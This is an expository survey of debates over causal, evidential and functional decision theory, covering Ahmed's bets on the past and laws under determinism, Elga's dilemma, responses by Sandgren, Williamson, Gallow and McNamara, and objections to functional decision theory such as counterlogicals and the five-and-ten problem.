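Ahmed imagines that Billy has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition, P, written on it. Suzie must choose between two bets by raising or lowering her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
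|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Before Suzie chooses, Billy tells her that P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she will now lower her hand. Suzie is certain that determinism is true, so she knows that if she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1, and that if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1.

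But if Lewis is right about counterfactuals, Suzie should raise her hand under CDT. P concerns the laws of our world, even when she is considering other worlds, so whether P is true in a world depends only on that world's state in 10 million BC. Lewis's closest worlds all match ours at that date. P therefore has the same truth value whichever way she moves her hand, and if *p* is her probability for P, the bets are worth:

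- Bet 1: 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1
- Bet 2: *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 whatever *p* is, so it dominates Bet 2, just as taking both boxes dominates taking one in Newcomb's problem. Yet Bet 1 is certain to lose, and a bookmaker who repeated the offer could take as much money from Suzie as he liked. Ahmed also shows that, on Lewis's account, raising her hand has the same payoffs as a bet at ten to one that the laws of nature will fail within the next five minutes, and Suzie is certain that they won't. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false.

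Defenders of CDT might object that the table contains impossible outcomes. Suzie knows she will neither win $10 nor lose $10, and without those two cells Bet 2 is clearly better. Ahmed replies that CDT itself requires including them. Suzie thinks P may be true. If it is, on Lewis's account it would still have been true if she had raised her hand, so she has to give some weight to winning $10.

Another response is that the case is just Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where two-boxers already accept that they do badly. Ahmed answers that everyone he asked "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", including causal decision theorists, preferred Bet 2. He adds that sensible people believe in determinism, whereas few believe in supernatural predictors. An informal poll is weak evidence, but two-boxers who also prefer Bet 2 need to explain how the case differs from Newcomb's problem.

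A defender of CDT could also deny that Suzie is free, and say that CDT applies only to free choices. Ahmed therefore describes a version with laws that involve chance. Q is a proposition about the distant past. Raising her hand wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while lowering it wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Given the laws, Q is 20% likely if she raises her hand and 80% likely if she lowers it. On average, people who raise their hands lose 20 cents and people who lower them gain 20 cents, but CDT still favors raising, by $2. This version is less persuasive than the original because it closely resembles Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 80% of the time, and a two-boxer can accept it calmly because raising her hand no longer guarantees a loss.

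### The bet on the laws

Ahmed's other case concerns the laws. In Elga's (2021) version, from *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, D is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are laws without exceptions, and the agent thinks D is more likely true than false. She can raise her hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D, and she cares only about being right. It seems obvious that she should endorse D.

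With Lewis's small miracles, CDT gives a different answer. Suppose D is true and she endorses it. If she had denied it, a miracle would have made D false, and she would still have been right. Now suppose D is true and she denies it. If she had endorsed it, a miracle would have made D false, and she would still have been wrong. In general, whenever she would be right to endorse D, she would also be right to deny it, so denial never has the lower expected utility.

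For example, suppose she is 95% sure of D. She thinks she is equally likely to endorse or deny it, whether or not it is true, and that if it is false, it would be false whatever she did. Being right is worth 1 and being wrong is worth 0.

- Endorse: 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475
- Deny: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.525

Dorr's account avoids this result, because D would still have been true if she had acted differently. But Williamson and Sandgren raise a parallel problem for it. Suppose a scientist who is certain of determinism is also nearly certain of H, the claim that the universe was once in a particular state, and must endorse or deny H in a paper. If the past would have been different had she acted differently, the argument about miracles applies again with H in place of D, and she may deny H despite being nearly certain of it.

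| Bet | CDT with small miracles | CDT with a different past |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie's bet on the past | The sure loss | The sure win |
| Bet on the laws | Denying D is permissible | Endorse D |
| Bet on history | Endorse H | Denying H is permissible |

### Elga's dilemma

Elga proves that a better theory of counterfactuals would not be enough to solve CDT's difficulty in the table. He considers all *suppositional* decision theories, which value an option by its expected utility, calculated with the probabilities the agent has when she supposes that she takes it. These include evidential decision theory (EDT) and most versions of CDT. Under EDT, an agent supposes an act by conditioning on it as she would on a piece of evidence. Versions of CDT use other methods, such as asking what would happen if she performed it.

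Elga pairs the bet on the laws with a case he calls "Newcomb on the past". The agent has the same two acts and the same probabilities, but different desires. H is now the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She gets a large benefit, M, if H is true, and a small one, T, if she keeps her hand down. She has no influence over H, so keeping her hand down is better by T either way. Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because of dominance has the same reason to keep their hand down in this case.

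If D is true, H must be true if she raises her hand and false if she keeps it down, so combinations that break this rule have probability 0. The remaining probabilities can be any numbers from 0 to 1, as long as each row adds up to 1.

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

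In the bet on the laws, raising her hand wins with probability *a*, and keeping it down wins with probability *d* + *f*. A theory that tells her to endorse D needs

*a* > *d* + *f*

In Newcomb on the past, raising her hand is worth M(*a* + *b*) and keeping it down is worth M*d* + T. A theory that tells her to keep it down however large M is compared with T needs

*a* + *b* ≤ *d*

The first requirement implies that *a* is greater than *d*, and the second implies that *a* is at most *d*, so no suppositional theory can satisfy both.

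A related proof turns the four claims about control into a claim about probabilities. Assume that the probabilities of H and D stay the same whichever act the agent supposes. Then *a* + *b* = *d*, and *a* and *e* both equal her probability for D. Since *d* + *e* + *f* = 1, we get 2*a* + *b* + *f* = 1, so *a* is at most 1/2. An agent who is more than 50% confident in D therefore can't keep both her view of the past and her view of the laws fixed when she considers different acts.

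A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) avoids the problem by raising her hand in both cases. Causal decision theorists have to make odd bets about the laws, give up some dominance reasoning, or adopt a theory that isn't suppositional. Elga, a causal decision theorist himself, thinks all three options are viable but wishes he didn't have to choose among them.

### Ignoring outcomes that would break the laws

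Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, accept that Suzie would win $10 if P were true and she raised her hand. They deny that this gives her any reason to raise it. She knows that winning the $10 would require a violation of the laws, so trying to win it is wishful thinking. Their *selective causal decision theory* has three steps:

1. For each act, cross out the states in which the act would violate the laws.
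2. Redistribute the agent's probabilities over the states that remain, in proportion.
3. Choose the act with the highest expected utility by these new probabilities.

In symbols, the value of an act A is

U(A) = Σ P(K | not X) × u(A, K)

where K runs over the states and X says that one of the states crossed out for A is the true one. For Suzie, raising her hand is possible only if P is false, so it is worth −$1. Lowering it is possible only if P is true, so it is worth $1. In an ordinary Newcomb's problem the agent crosses nothing out and takes both boxes.

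Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce defend CDT more simply, by arguing that Suzie doesn't face a real decision. Sobel thinks a consistent agent in her position can't regard both acts as open. Sandgren and Williamson reply that by this standard nobody who believes in determinism ever faces a decision. Joyce's version is more careful, because it excludes only problems in which the payoffs depend on facts that settle which act the agent performs. Sandgren and Williamson answer it with a case where each state rules out just one of three acts.

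| | P (rules out A1) | Q (rules out A2) | R (rules out A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Whichever state is true, the agent still has two acts available, so it is hard to deny that she has a choice. If P is likely enough, ordinary CDT favors A1 because it counts a payoff of 100 that she can never get. Under selective CDT, A1 is worth 0 and the other two acts are worth 10 each.

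The main difficulty is saying how sure an agent must be before she may ignore an outcome. Suppose Suzie is only 99% sure that P determines which bet she takes. If she must be certain, she should treat the case like Newcomb's problem and raise her hand, so a tiny loss of confidence reverses the advice. A lower threshold looks arbitrary. A third suggestion is that she may ignore an outcome if she knows that it would violate the laws, but then the advice depends on a theory of knowledge. Sandgren and Williamson don't choose between these options.

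Selective CDT can also recommend one-boxing. Suppose a deterministic program is certain that the predictor has run an exact copy of it on hardware that never fails. The program could take both boxes and find the million only if something violated the laws. It should exclude that outcome, along with taking one box and finding nothing. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000.

Boris Kment has proposed a new theory that ties the choice of decision theory more directly to determinism. As Elga roughly summarizes it, an agent should evaluate each option by assuming that the option is compatible with every truth she cannot causally influence. Under determinism, Suzie's raising her hand is compatible with the past and the laws only if they determine that she raises it. If she is certain of determinism, she should therefore assume that P is false when she evaluates raising her hand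 and true when she evaluates lowering it, so she takes the winning bet.

On this view, an agent in Newcomb's problem who is certain that the past and the laws fix her act should evaluate one-boxing on the assumption that they have led her to one-box. Given that assumption, the predictor has probably filled the box, so she should take one box, as EDT recommends. An agent who is certain that nothing has yet settled her act learns nothing from the assumption, so she should take both boxes, as CDT recommends. A drawback is that two people who agree about the boxes and the predictor should choose differently because they disagree about determinism. Two-boxers have usually thought their dominance argument works whether or not determinism is true.

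### Keeping both the past and the laws fixed

Selective CDT doesn't help with the original bet on the laws. The agent there doesn't know which act D would determine, so she has nothing to cross out. Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways to hold the laws fixed in that bet.

One way is to include *impossible worlds*, which are ways things could not be. They follow Daniel Nolan, who argues that the closest world where someone acts differently can have exactly our past and our laws, even though these entail that she doesn't act differently. Endorsing D then wins if and only if D is true, so for an agent who is 95% sure of D, endorsing it is worth 0.95 and denying it 0.05. Without a further restriction, the closest world where she doesn't endorse D might be one where she both endorses it and doesn't, and where she wins anyway. They therefore add a rule that, other things being equal, a world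 with fewer impossibilities is closer.

The other reading takes the bet to be about our world in particular. If D is true in our world, then "our world obeys D" stays true even when the agent considers worlds where D fails, so a miracle there can't make her lose. But the statement is then either true in every possible world or false in every one. Some theories of probability would therefore give it a probability of 1 or 0, which is useless to a scientist who isn't sure whether D is true. Someone could also insist that the bet is about whichever world results from her act. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this wouldn't be a coherent decision, because the states would depend on the acts.

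Both methods bring Suzie's problem back, since her dominance argument works again once P is fixed. They are therefore combined with selective CDT. Elga worries that repairs of this kind give up fairly basic assumptions of the framework, which someone then has to replace.

Gallow keeps claims 1 to 3 and gives up claim 4. He evaluates counterfactuals with *causal models*, which are sets of variables with equations for how some influence others. In one example, the first bet pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one, and the second pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. In his model, the winnings depend on the bet and on whether a miracle occurs, but the choice of bet doesn't affect whether one occurs. The absence of a miracle therefore stays fixed when the agent considers switching bets, so she should take the first bet. A separate model gives the same answer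 when the bets are on the initial conditions of the universe.

On Gallow's view, a correct model must allow every combination of values for its variables. No correct model can contain the agent's act, the complete initial conditions and the absence of miracles together, because the initial conditions and the laws exclude the act she doesn't take. Gallow can therefore accept claims 1 and 2 without combining them to reach the contradiction. But his account also means that we can't always combine two facts about what would have happened, as people constantly do when planning. It also doesn't automatically help Suzie. If her act has no influence on P, she should hold P fixed, and the losing bet still dominates.

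McNamara thinks CDT should be more sensitive to context. He borrows W. V. Quine's question of whether Caesar, had he fought in Korea, would have used nuclear weapons or catapults. Either answer can be right, depending on which facts are salient. For a decision, McNamara starts with a question about something the agent's act doesn't influence, such as how much money is in the opaque box. The closest worlds must share the actual answer to that question. The contents of the box therefore stay fixed in Newcomb's problem, so the agent takes both boxes, and the truth of D stays fixed in the bet on the laws, so she endorses D.

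If Suzie asks whether P is true, her bet has the payoffs in Billy's table, and raising her hand dominates. If she asks instead whether the laws will hold, the payoffs are as follows:

| | The laws hold | The laws fail |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | Lose $1 | Win $10 |
| Lower hand | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

She is certain that the laws will hold, so by this table she should lower it. McNamara develops a way to handle decisions that raise competing questions, and concludes that the winning bet is the right one. His approach lets the kind of supposition an agent makes vary between decisions, so she can two-box and also bet sensibly on the laws. Elga had suggested something similar, but warned that it is not obvious how the kind of supposition should depend on the decision, especially in cases that mix a bet on the laws with Newcomb on the past.

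In her reply to Elga, Melissa Fusco also denies that the same suppositional probabilities must apply to both of his cases. Under CDT, the values of an agent's options can change as she becomes more confident about what she will do, and the two cases give her different reasons to act. The letters *a* to *f* may then stand for different numbers in the two cases, so the two requirements needn't conflict. The drawback is that CDT's advice then depends on how confident the agent already is about her own choice. Elga also stipulates that the agent has the same probabilities in both cases, so Fusco needs a reason to let them differ during deliberation.

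### When expected utilities are undefined

Alexander Pruss argues that the values CDT assigns to options are undefined if determinism is true. McNamara quotes a similar argument from Brian Hedden. Some versions of CDT calculate the value of an act A as

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A, K)

where each K is a *dependency hypothesis*, a description of how outcomes depend on the agent's acts, and V(A, K) is the average utility she expects given both A and K. To calculate that average, she has to divide by the probability that A and K are both true. If K describes everything her act doesn't cause, it includes the complete past and the laws, and under determinism it entails a single act. For any other act, the probability of A and K together is 0, and she can't divide by 0.

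The argument depends on how much information goes into K. McNamara replies that a dependency hypothesis needs to include only the relevant background, such as whether the opaque box contains the million. This background is compatible with taking one box or both, so all the values are defined. The reply works for ordinary decisions but helps less in Suzie's case. She is certain of determinism, so her probability for P being true while she raises her hand is 0, however little else the hypothesis includes. To give that outcome a value, she has to ask what would happen if she raised her hand anyway, and Lewis and Dorr disagreed about how to answer that.

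### Interventions from outside nature

Gallow's models also show why naturalists object to CDT. When an act has causes in the model, he works out what would have happened under a different act by deleting the equation that links the act to its causes, setting the act to a new value and recalculating its effects. This is often called an *intervention*. Naturalists object that nothing like it happens when a physical agent decides, because a program's output comes from its code and its input, and nothing else sets it. Lewis's small miracle seems to have the same defect, because it makes a neuron fire when the laws imply that it won't. If Suzie took such a model literally, she would think that her act had no causes in the distant past, and she would lose a dollar.

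Causal decision theorists can reply that an intervention is only a way of supposing something. An engineer can calculate what would happen if a bridge lost one of its supports without explaining how it was lost. Elga's definition of a suppositional theory fits this reply because it requires only that the act have probability 1 once the agent supposes it, however the act came about. Conditioning, which EDT uses, is another way of supposing.

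This answers the charge that CDT commits anyone to uncaused choices, but it doesn't show that cutting an act off from its causes is a good way to compare options. A follower of EDT who supposes that Suzie raises her hand considers worlds that obey the laws and have a past that leads to hand-raising, so no miracle is needed. Cutting the act off is harmless when the agent cares only about its effects, as the student does when she decides whether to study. It matters when the payoff depends on the causes of the act, or on something else that those causes produce. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's make-up can lead both to her choice and to the predictor's forecast, and an intervention on the act removes the link between them. Two-boxers think she should compare her options this way, so the naturalist complaint doesn't settle the problem.

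### Choosing policies doesn't remove the difficulty

Suzie has only one situation to plan for, so her policies are to raise her hand or to lower it. Choosing early would help her in Newcomb's problem but not here, because nobody can influence the state of the world in 10 million BC. If a friend offered the day before to tie her hand down, she would decline under CDT with Lewis's miracles, even if he added $8, because raising her hand would still appear to be worth $1 more. She would then lose $1 instead of gaining $9.

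Elga's proof also applies to policies, because it requires only that the options exclude one another and that the agent evaluates each by supposing it. Anyone who ranks policies this way has to give up one of the same two answers. An evidential policy chooser gives up the dominance reasoning in Newcomb on the past, and a causal one has to find a repair.

An agent choosing a policy also needs to specify what else would be different if its policy were different. Suppose the trading program in the blackmail case would actually pay, and it considers what would happen if it refused. If a small miracle caused the refusal, the code would still be exactly as the researcher read it, and a circuit would misfire when the demand arrived. The virus would already be out, so refusing would cost $50 million more than paying. Supposing a microscopic difference in the past doesn't obviously help, because the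 researcher could still have read the same code and made the same forecast. Refusing is better only if the program supposes a difference that also changes the researcher's forecast. Functional decision theory uses subjunctive dependence to account for that change.

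## Treating the decision as the output of a function

Under functional decision theory (FDT), the trading program in the blackmail case evaluates refusal by supposing that its decision function outputs "refuse" when the demand arrives. The program computes this function when it decides, and the researcher works out the same function's output by reading the code, so the supposition determines both what the program does and what the researcher predicts.

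### Subjunctive dependence

When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behavior *subjunctively depends* on that function. They use calculators to distinguish this relation from causation and mere correlation. A scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, so what she writes depends causally on the display. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If another calculator in Tokyo computes the same sum, its display depends on the same arithmetic, although neither machine affects the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are only correlated, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

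Two calculators on Earth usually have a shared history that explains why they agree. But if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would also agree, without any common cause.

A predictor's forecast can depend on the agent's function even if the predictor doesn't run the agent's own code. She can use a mental model, notes on paper or a computer simulation. An imperfect model weakens the dependence but doesn't eliminate it. The lesion in the smoking lesion problem, however, isn't a model of anyone's reasoning, so an agent who follows FDT holds her risk of cancer fixed when she compares smoking with not smoking, and she smokes.

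### The procedure and its formula

FDT uses the same kind of graph as causal decision theory (CDT), but the agent intervenes at a different place in it. She proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a graph with a node for each relevant fact and arrows to whatever depends on it. Include a node for the output of her decision function, given her present beliefs and observations.
2. Draw arrows from that node to her act and to everything else that computes or accurately models the function, such as a forecast.
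3. Set the node to one of its possible outputs. Recalculate everything that the arrows lead to, and leave the rest unchanged.
4. Calculate the expected utility of the result.
5. Repeat this for the other outputs, and perform the act that corresponds to the best one.

In symbols, the agent chooses

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(F = a)]

P is her probability distribution, G is the graph, and x is what she has observed. F is the node for the output of FDT on exactly these inputs, and a runs over the available acts. V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value. do(F = a) means setting F to a and updating only what depends on F according to G. argmax picks the act with the highest expected value.

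The formula refers to itself because it uses the agent's model, which contains a node for the formula's own output. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this is harmless. The agent needs a name for the output but doesn't need to know its value in advance, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

| Theory | What the agent supposes | What can differ as a result | How she uses an observation x |
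|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | She learns that she does a | Everything correlated with doing a | Updates her probabilities on x |
| CDT | Her act is set to a | The effects of the act | Updates her probabilities on x |
| FDT | Her function's output is set to a | Everything that depends on the output | Treats x as the function's input |

The last column shows why FDT can recommend refusing even after the virus is out. The program sets the output for the input "demand received". If that output is "refuse", the researcher probably never sends a demand. The program is therefore comparing paying with a situation in which it is probably not being blackmailed.

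The procedure works only if the graph is right. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has developed methods for inferring causal arrows from observations and experiments, but nobody has an equivalent method for the non-causal arrows that FDT also needs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### Playing against a twin

In the *psychological twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. They know that they reason the same way from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs are as follows, and her twin's are symmetrical.

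| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under CDT, defecting dominates, as two-boxing does in Newcomb's problem, because it pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The agent and her twin both reason this way, so they both defect and get $1,000 each.

Under FDT, she draws arrows from one node to both players' acts. If she sets the node to "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She never considers the other two cells, because they would require the same function to give different outputs for the same input. She cooperates even if she doesn't care what happens to her twin.

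The players' choices don't have to match perfectly. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

- Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

With these payoffs, cooperation is better if the players make the same choice more than 75% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein add that a programmer who could alter just one of two identical players after they were copied should make it defect. The alteration wouldn't change what the other player does, whereas the output of the function they share determines what both do.

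FDT can even recommend an act that is dominated according to CDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes a case in which Death has perfectly predicted where an agent will be and is waiting there. If she goes to Damascus or Aleppo, she gets 0 if Death finds her and 1,000 if he doesn't. If she climbs Mount Olympus, she gets 500 if Death finds her, because she can talk with the gods after dying, and −1 if he doesn't. Wherever Death is, Olympus is worse than either city, so under CDT she goes to a city and gets 0. Under FDT, Death's location depends on the output of her function, so she climbs the mountain and gets 500.

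### XOR blackmail

Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends cooperating with the twin and climbing Olympus. It comes apart from FDT in *XOR blackmail*, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two claims is true. An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of these claims holds:

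- She has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter.
- She has termites and won't pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this, and the agent has just received it.

| What she does if a letter arrives | She has termites | She has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

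Under EDT, she compares the two cells in which a letter arrives. Paying would mean that she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing would mean that she has them and loses $1,000,000. She pays. Under FDT, the letter depends on her function's output, but the termites don't. If her prior probability of termites is t, her expected losses are

- Pay: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000
- Refuse: t × $1,000,000

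If t is 1%, a payer loses $10,990 on average and a refuser loses $10,000. Paying only changes the circumstances in which the letter arrives. In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher demands $100 million from the trading program, which assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A program that pays loses $100.2 million on average, and one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

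CDT also recommends refusing, but for a different reason. Suppose the agent has termites and refuses to pay. According to CDT, if she had paid, the letter would still have come, which would mean the perfect predictor had made a mistake. According to FDT, the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter.

A follower of EDT would also refuse if she could choose her policy before any letter arrived, because her choice of policy is no evidence about termites. The case therefore counts only against using EDT to choose acts after the letter has arrived.

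### A function has only one output

If the agent's function outputs "refuse" for a given input, it does so as necessarily as 6288 and 1048 add up to 7336, so supposing that it outputs "pay" means supposing something logically impossible. A conditional with an impossible "if" part is a *counterlogical*, and an agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) needs one to evaluate each option she rejects.

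Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a good theory of counterlogicals. They also argue that followers of CDT face a similar difficulty in a deterministic world, because the past and the laws of nature rule out every act but one. The comparison is only partly right. A world with Lewis's small miracle breaks our laws but can be described without contradiction, whereas no consistent world exists in which 6288 and 1048 add up to 3159.

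Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, published the criticisms he had made when he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. He thinks that a CDT agent who considers taking one box needn't suppose anything impossible, because she can imagine a world in which her decision process leads her to take one box. He also raises three problems with counterlogicals:

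- In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from an impossible assumption, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT actually recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing would imply both that the box is empty and that it contains a million.
- An agent who makes the supposition presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. These axioms entail that the supposition is false, so her revised probabilities break the rules of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by Joyce about expected utility covers FDT, but the theorem requires probabilities that obey those rules.
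- If the function's output in one problem were different, its outputs in other problems might be different too. The agent could then end up choosing an act because of what a different act would achieve in another problem.

MacAskill makes a related complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. When he tries to imagine a world in which a simple sum has a different answer, he imagines one with radically different laws of nature and perhaps no atoms. Imagining such a world doesn't help an agent choose between boxes.

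Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason well about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. They add that an agent doesn't need a general theory of impossibility. She only has to answer questions such as how a forecast would change if her function had a different output, and people already do this reasonably well when they notice that someone is predicting them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situations she imagines to notes on scratch paper, which can be useful without describing a complete possible world. This is a fair defense of reasoning about an unknown output, but it gives no rule for an agent who already knows her output and wants to know what a different one would have achieved.

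### The five-and-ten problem

One way to make "if my function outputs a, the outcome is o" precise is to treat it as a statement the agent can try to prove. But in formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Demski and Garrabrant show in *Embedded Agency* how this can lead an agent to a bad choice.

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and how its choice determines what it gets. In a simplified version, it searches for a proof of this statement, which we can call S:

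If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0.

If the agent finds a proof of S, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. That looks like a sensible design, because the agent settles for $5 only if it can prove that taking the $10 is worse. Yet it takes the $5, for the following reason:

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, simply because its "if" part is false.
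3. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this conditional from its own code.
4. According to Löb's theorem, if a system of arithmetic of the usual kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.
5. So S has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem shows that a reliable system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. This is surprising because it seems that such a system should be able to prove this about any statement. An agent with a limited search needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, but the idea is the same. The agent's proof is also correct, but the statement about the $10 is true only because the agent leaves the $10 behind. It does not describe what the agent would have received by taking it.

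Soares and Fallenstein describe a search that avoids the trap. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looking for a policy that it can prove leads to each one, and adopts the first such policy it finds. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with $10. It could prove that taking the $5 yields $10 only if it could prove that it won't take the $5. But finding a proof that taking the $5 yields $10 would make it take the $5, so a consistent system can't contain such a proof. The agent does find a proof that taking the $10 yields $10, so it takes the $10. They cite a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that this procedure reliably finds the best policy for which it can prove an outcome.

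The result holds when the procedure evaluates its own choice. Suppose it instead evaluates a simple program that always outputs "low", in a game where "high" is worth 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. Because it can prove that the program never outputs "medium", it can also prove that "medium" would be worth 3, and it may call "medium" the best option. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "low" written on it would also count as an agent with options. The procedure also needs an unlimited ability to determine whether proofs exist, and it can't handle outcomes that depend on chance.

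### Uncertain outputs and different functions

An agent can suppose something logically false without deriving everything from the contradiction, as long as it doesn't yet know that the supposition is false. Uncertainty about facts that logic settles is called *logical uncertainty*. For example, someone can know the rules of arithmetic and a program's code without knowing what the program will print. Likewise, an agent that is still deliberating can assign a probability to each of its possible outputs and estimate the payoff conditional on each.

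The method fails if the agent becomes certain of its output, because the other outputs then have probability 0 and the agent can't condition on them. Near-certainty also causes problems. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an EDT agent choosing between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she is almost sure that she will take the $1, taking the $100 is strong evidence that a cosmic ray has struck, so it looks like a net loss of $900. She therefore takes the $1, which makes her original belief correct.

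An agent that conditions on its function's outputs could make a similar mistake. Soares and Fallenstein warn that conditioning on logical facts may bring back many of the problems of evidential decision theory (EDT). When they wrote, they knew of no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty.

The other proposal is to suppose that the agent has a different function, which isn't a contradiction because different agents do have different functions. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version in which an agent works out how well she would do with each function on a list and imitates the best. They object that the predictor forecasts the output of her actual function. For the forecast to change too, she has to suppose that everyone who models her actual function predicts as if it behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

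Schwarz suggests that the agent could more simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in the problem she faces. That supposition could be true or false, and he doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares use a mathematical falsehood instead. His suggestion works well for the trading program, because if the program had been the kind that refuses, the researcher would have read different code and predicted a refusal. It is less helpful in the twin prisoner's dilemma. If the twins were built separately, one could have been a different kind of agent while the other stayed the same. To justify cooperating, an agent has to suppose that everyone who reasons as she does would also be different, and she then has to say who they are.

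### Which systems compute the same function

Identifying copies of an agent's algorithm is hard even when the agents are computer programs. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an opponent could run the algorithm in an unfamiliar programming language or deliberately disguise it. Soares and Levinstein concede that FDT also needs a theory of how similar two algorithms are, and that no complete one exists.

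MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two run the same algorithm if the foreign sign means "positive", but different algorithms if it means "negative". He concludes that whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, depends on an arbitrary choice about how to interpret symbols.

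FDT can handle this particular example, because two systems can depend on the same function without giving the same output. Soares and Fallenstein draw an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the imperfect opponent's act, even though that opponent sometimes does the opposite of what the agent does. Both displays depend on the sum however we interpret the minus sign, and someone who knows the convention can work out one from the other.

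MacAskill's wider point is harder to answer. On most accounts of physical computation, a process computes a function if we can map its states onto the steps of the calculation, and one process can have many such mappings. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's function. Supposing that the function had a different output would then mean supposing that the economy was different too, even though the economy is irrelevant to her choice. A defender of FDT could count only mappings that help someone predict the output, which would exclude those that people can construct only once they know the output. Yudkowsky and Soares don't develop such an account, and they take no position on what computations are.

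The psychopath button, a case devised by the philosopher Andy Egan, shows that the right graph can be unclear even when nobody disputes the facts. An agent would like to press a button that kills all psychopaths, but she believes that only a psychopath would press it, and she doesn't want to die. Soares and Levinstein say the case can be modeled in several ways. They prefer to treat being a psychopath as depending on the outputs of the agent's function, which implies that she shouldn't press. They also mention a model in which psychopathy partly controls the agent's acts without depending on her function. FDT doesn't determine which model is right.

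Schwarz's *Procreation* case concerns how many people the supposition covers. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would still be glad to exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them, which makes him miserable. A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that if each generation is guaranteed to choose as the previous one did, the story requires an endless line of ancestors. Schwarz answered that he meant only that the father probably made the same choice.

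### From correlation to prediction

In another of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem, the English tend to take both, and the predictor predicts from the agent's nationality alone. The predictor's method doesn't resemble the agent's reasoning, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most realistic ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of the problem that motivated it.

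Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders of FDT should accept this. MacAskill replies that FDT then loses much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Demski's answer is better for a defender of FDT, because an agent's nationality, and therefore the forecast, stays the same whatever her function outputs. The answer is unattractive only to people who favor one-boxing because one-boxers tend to be richer, which is an evidential reason.

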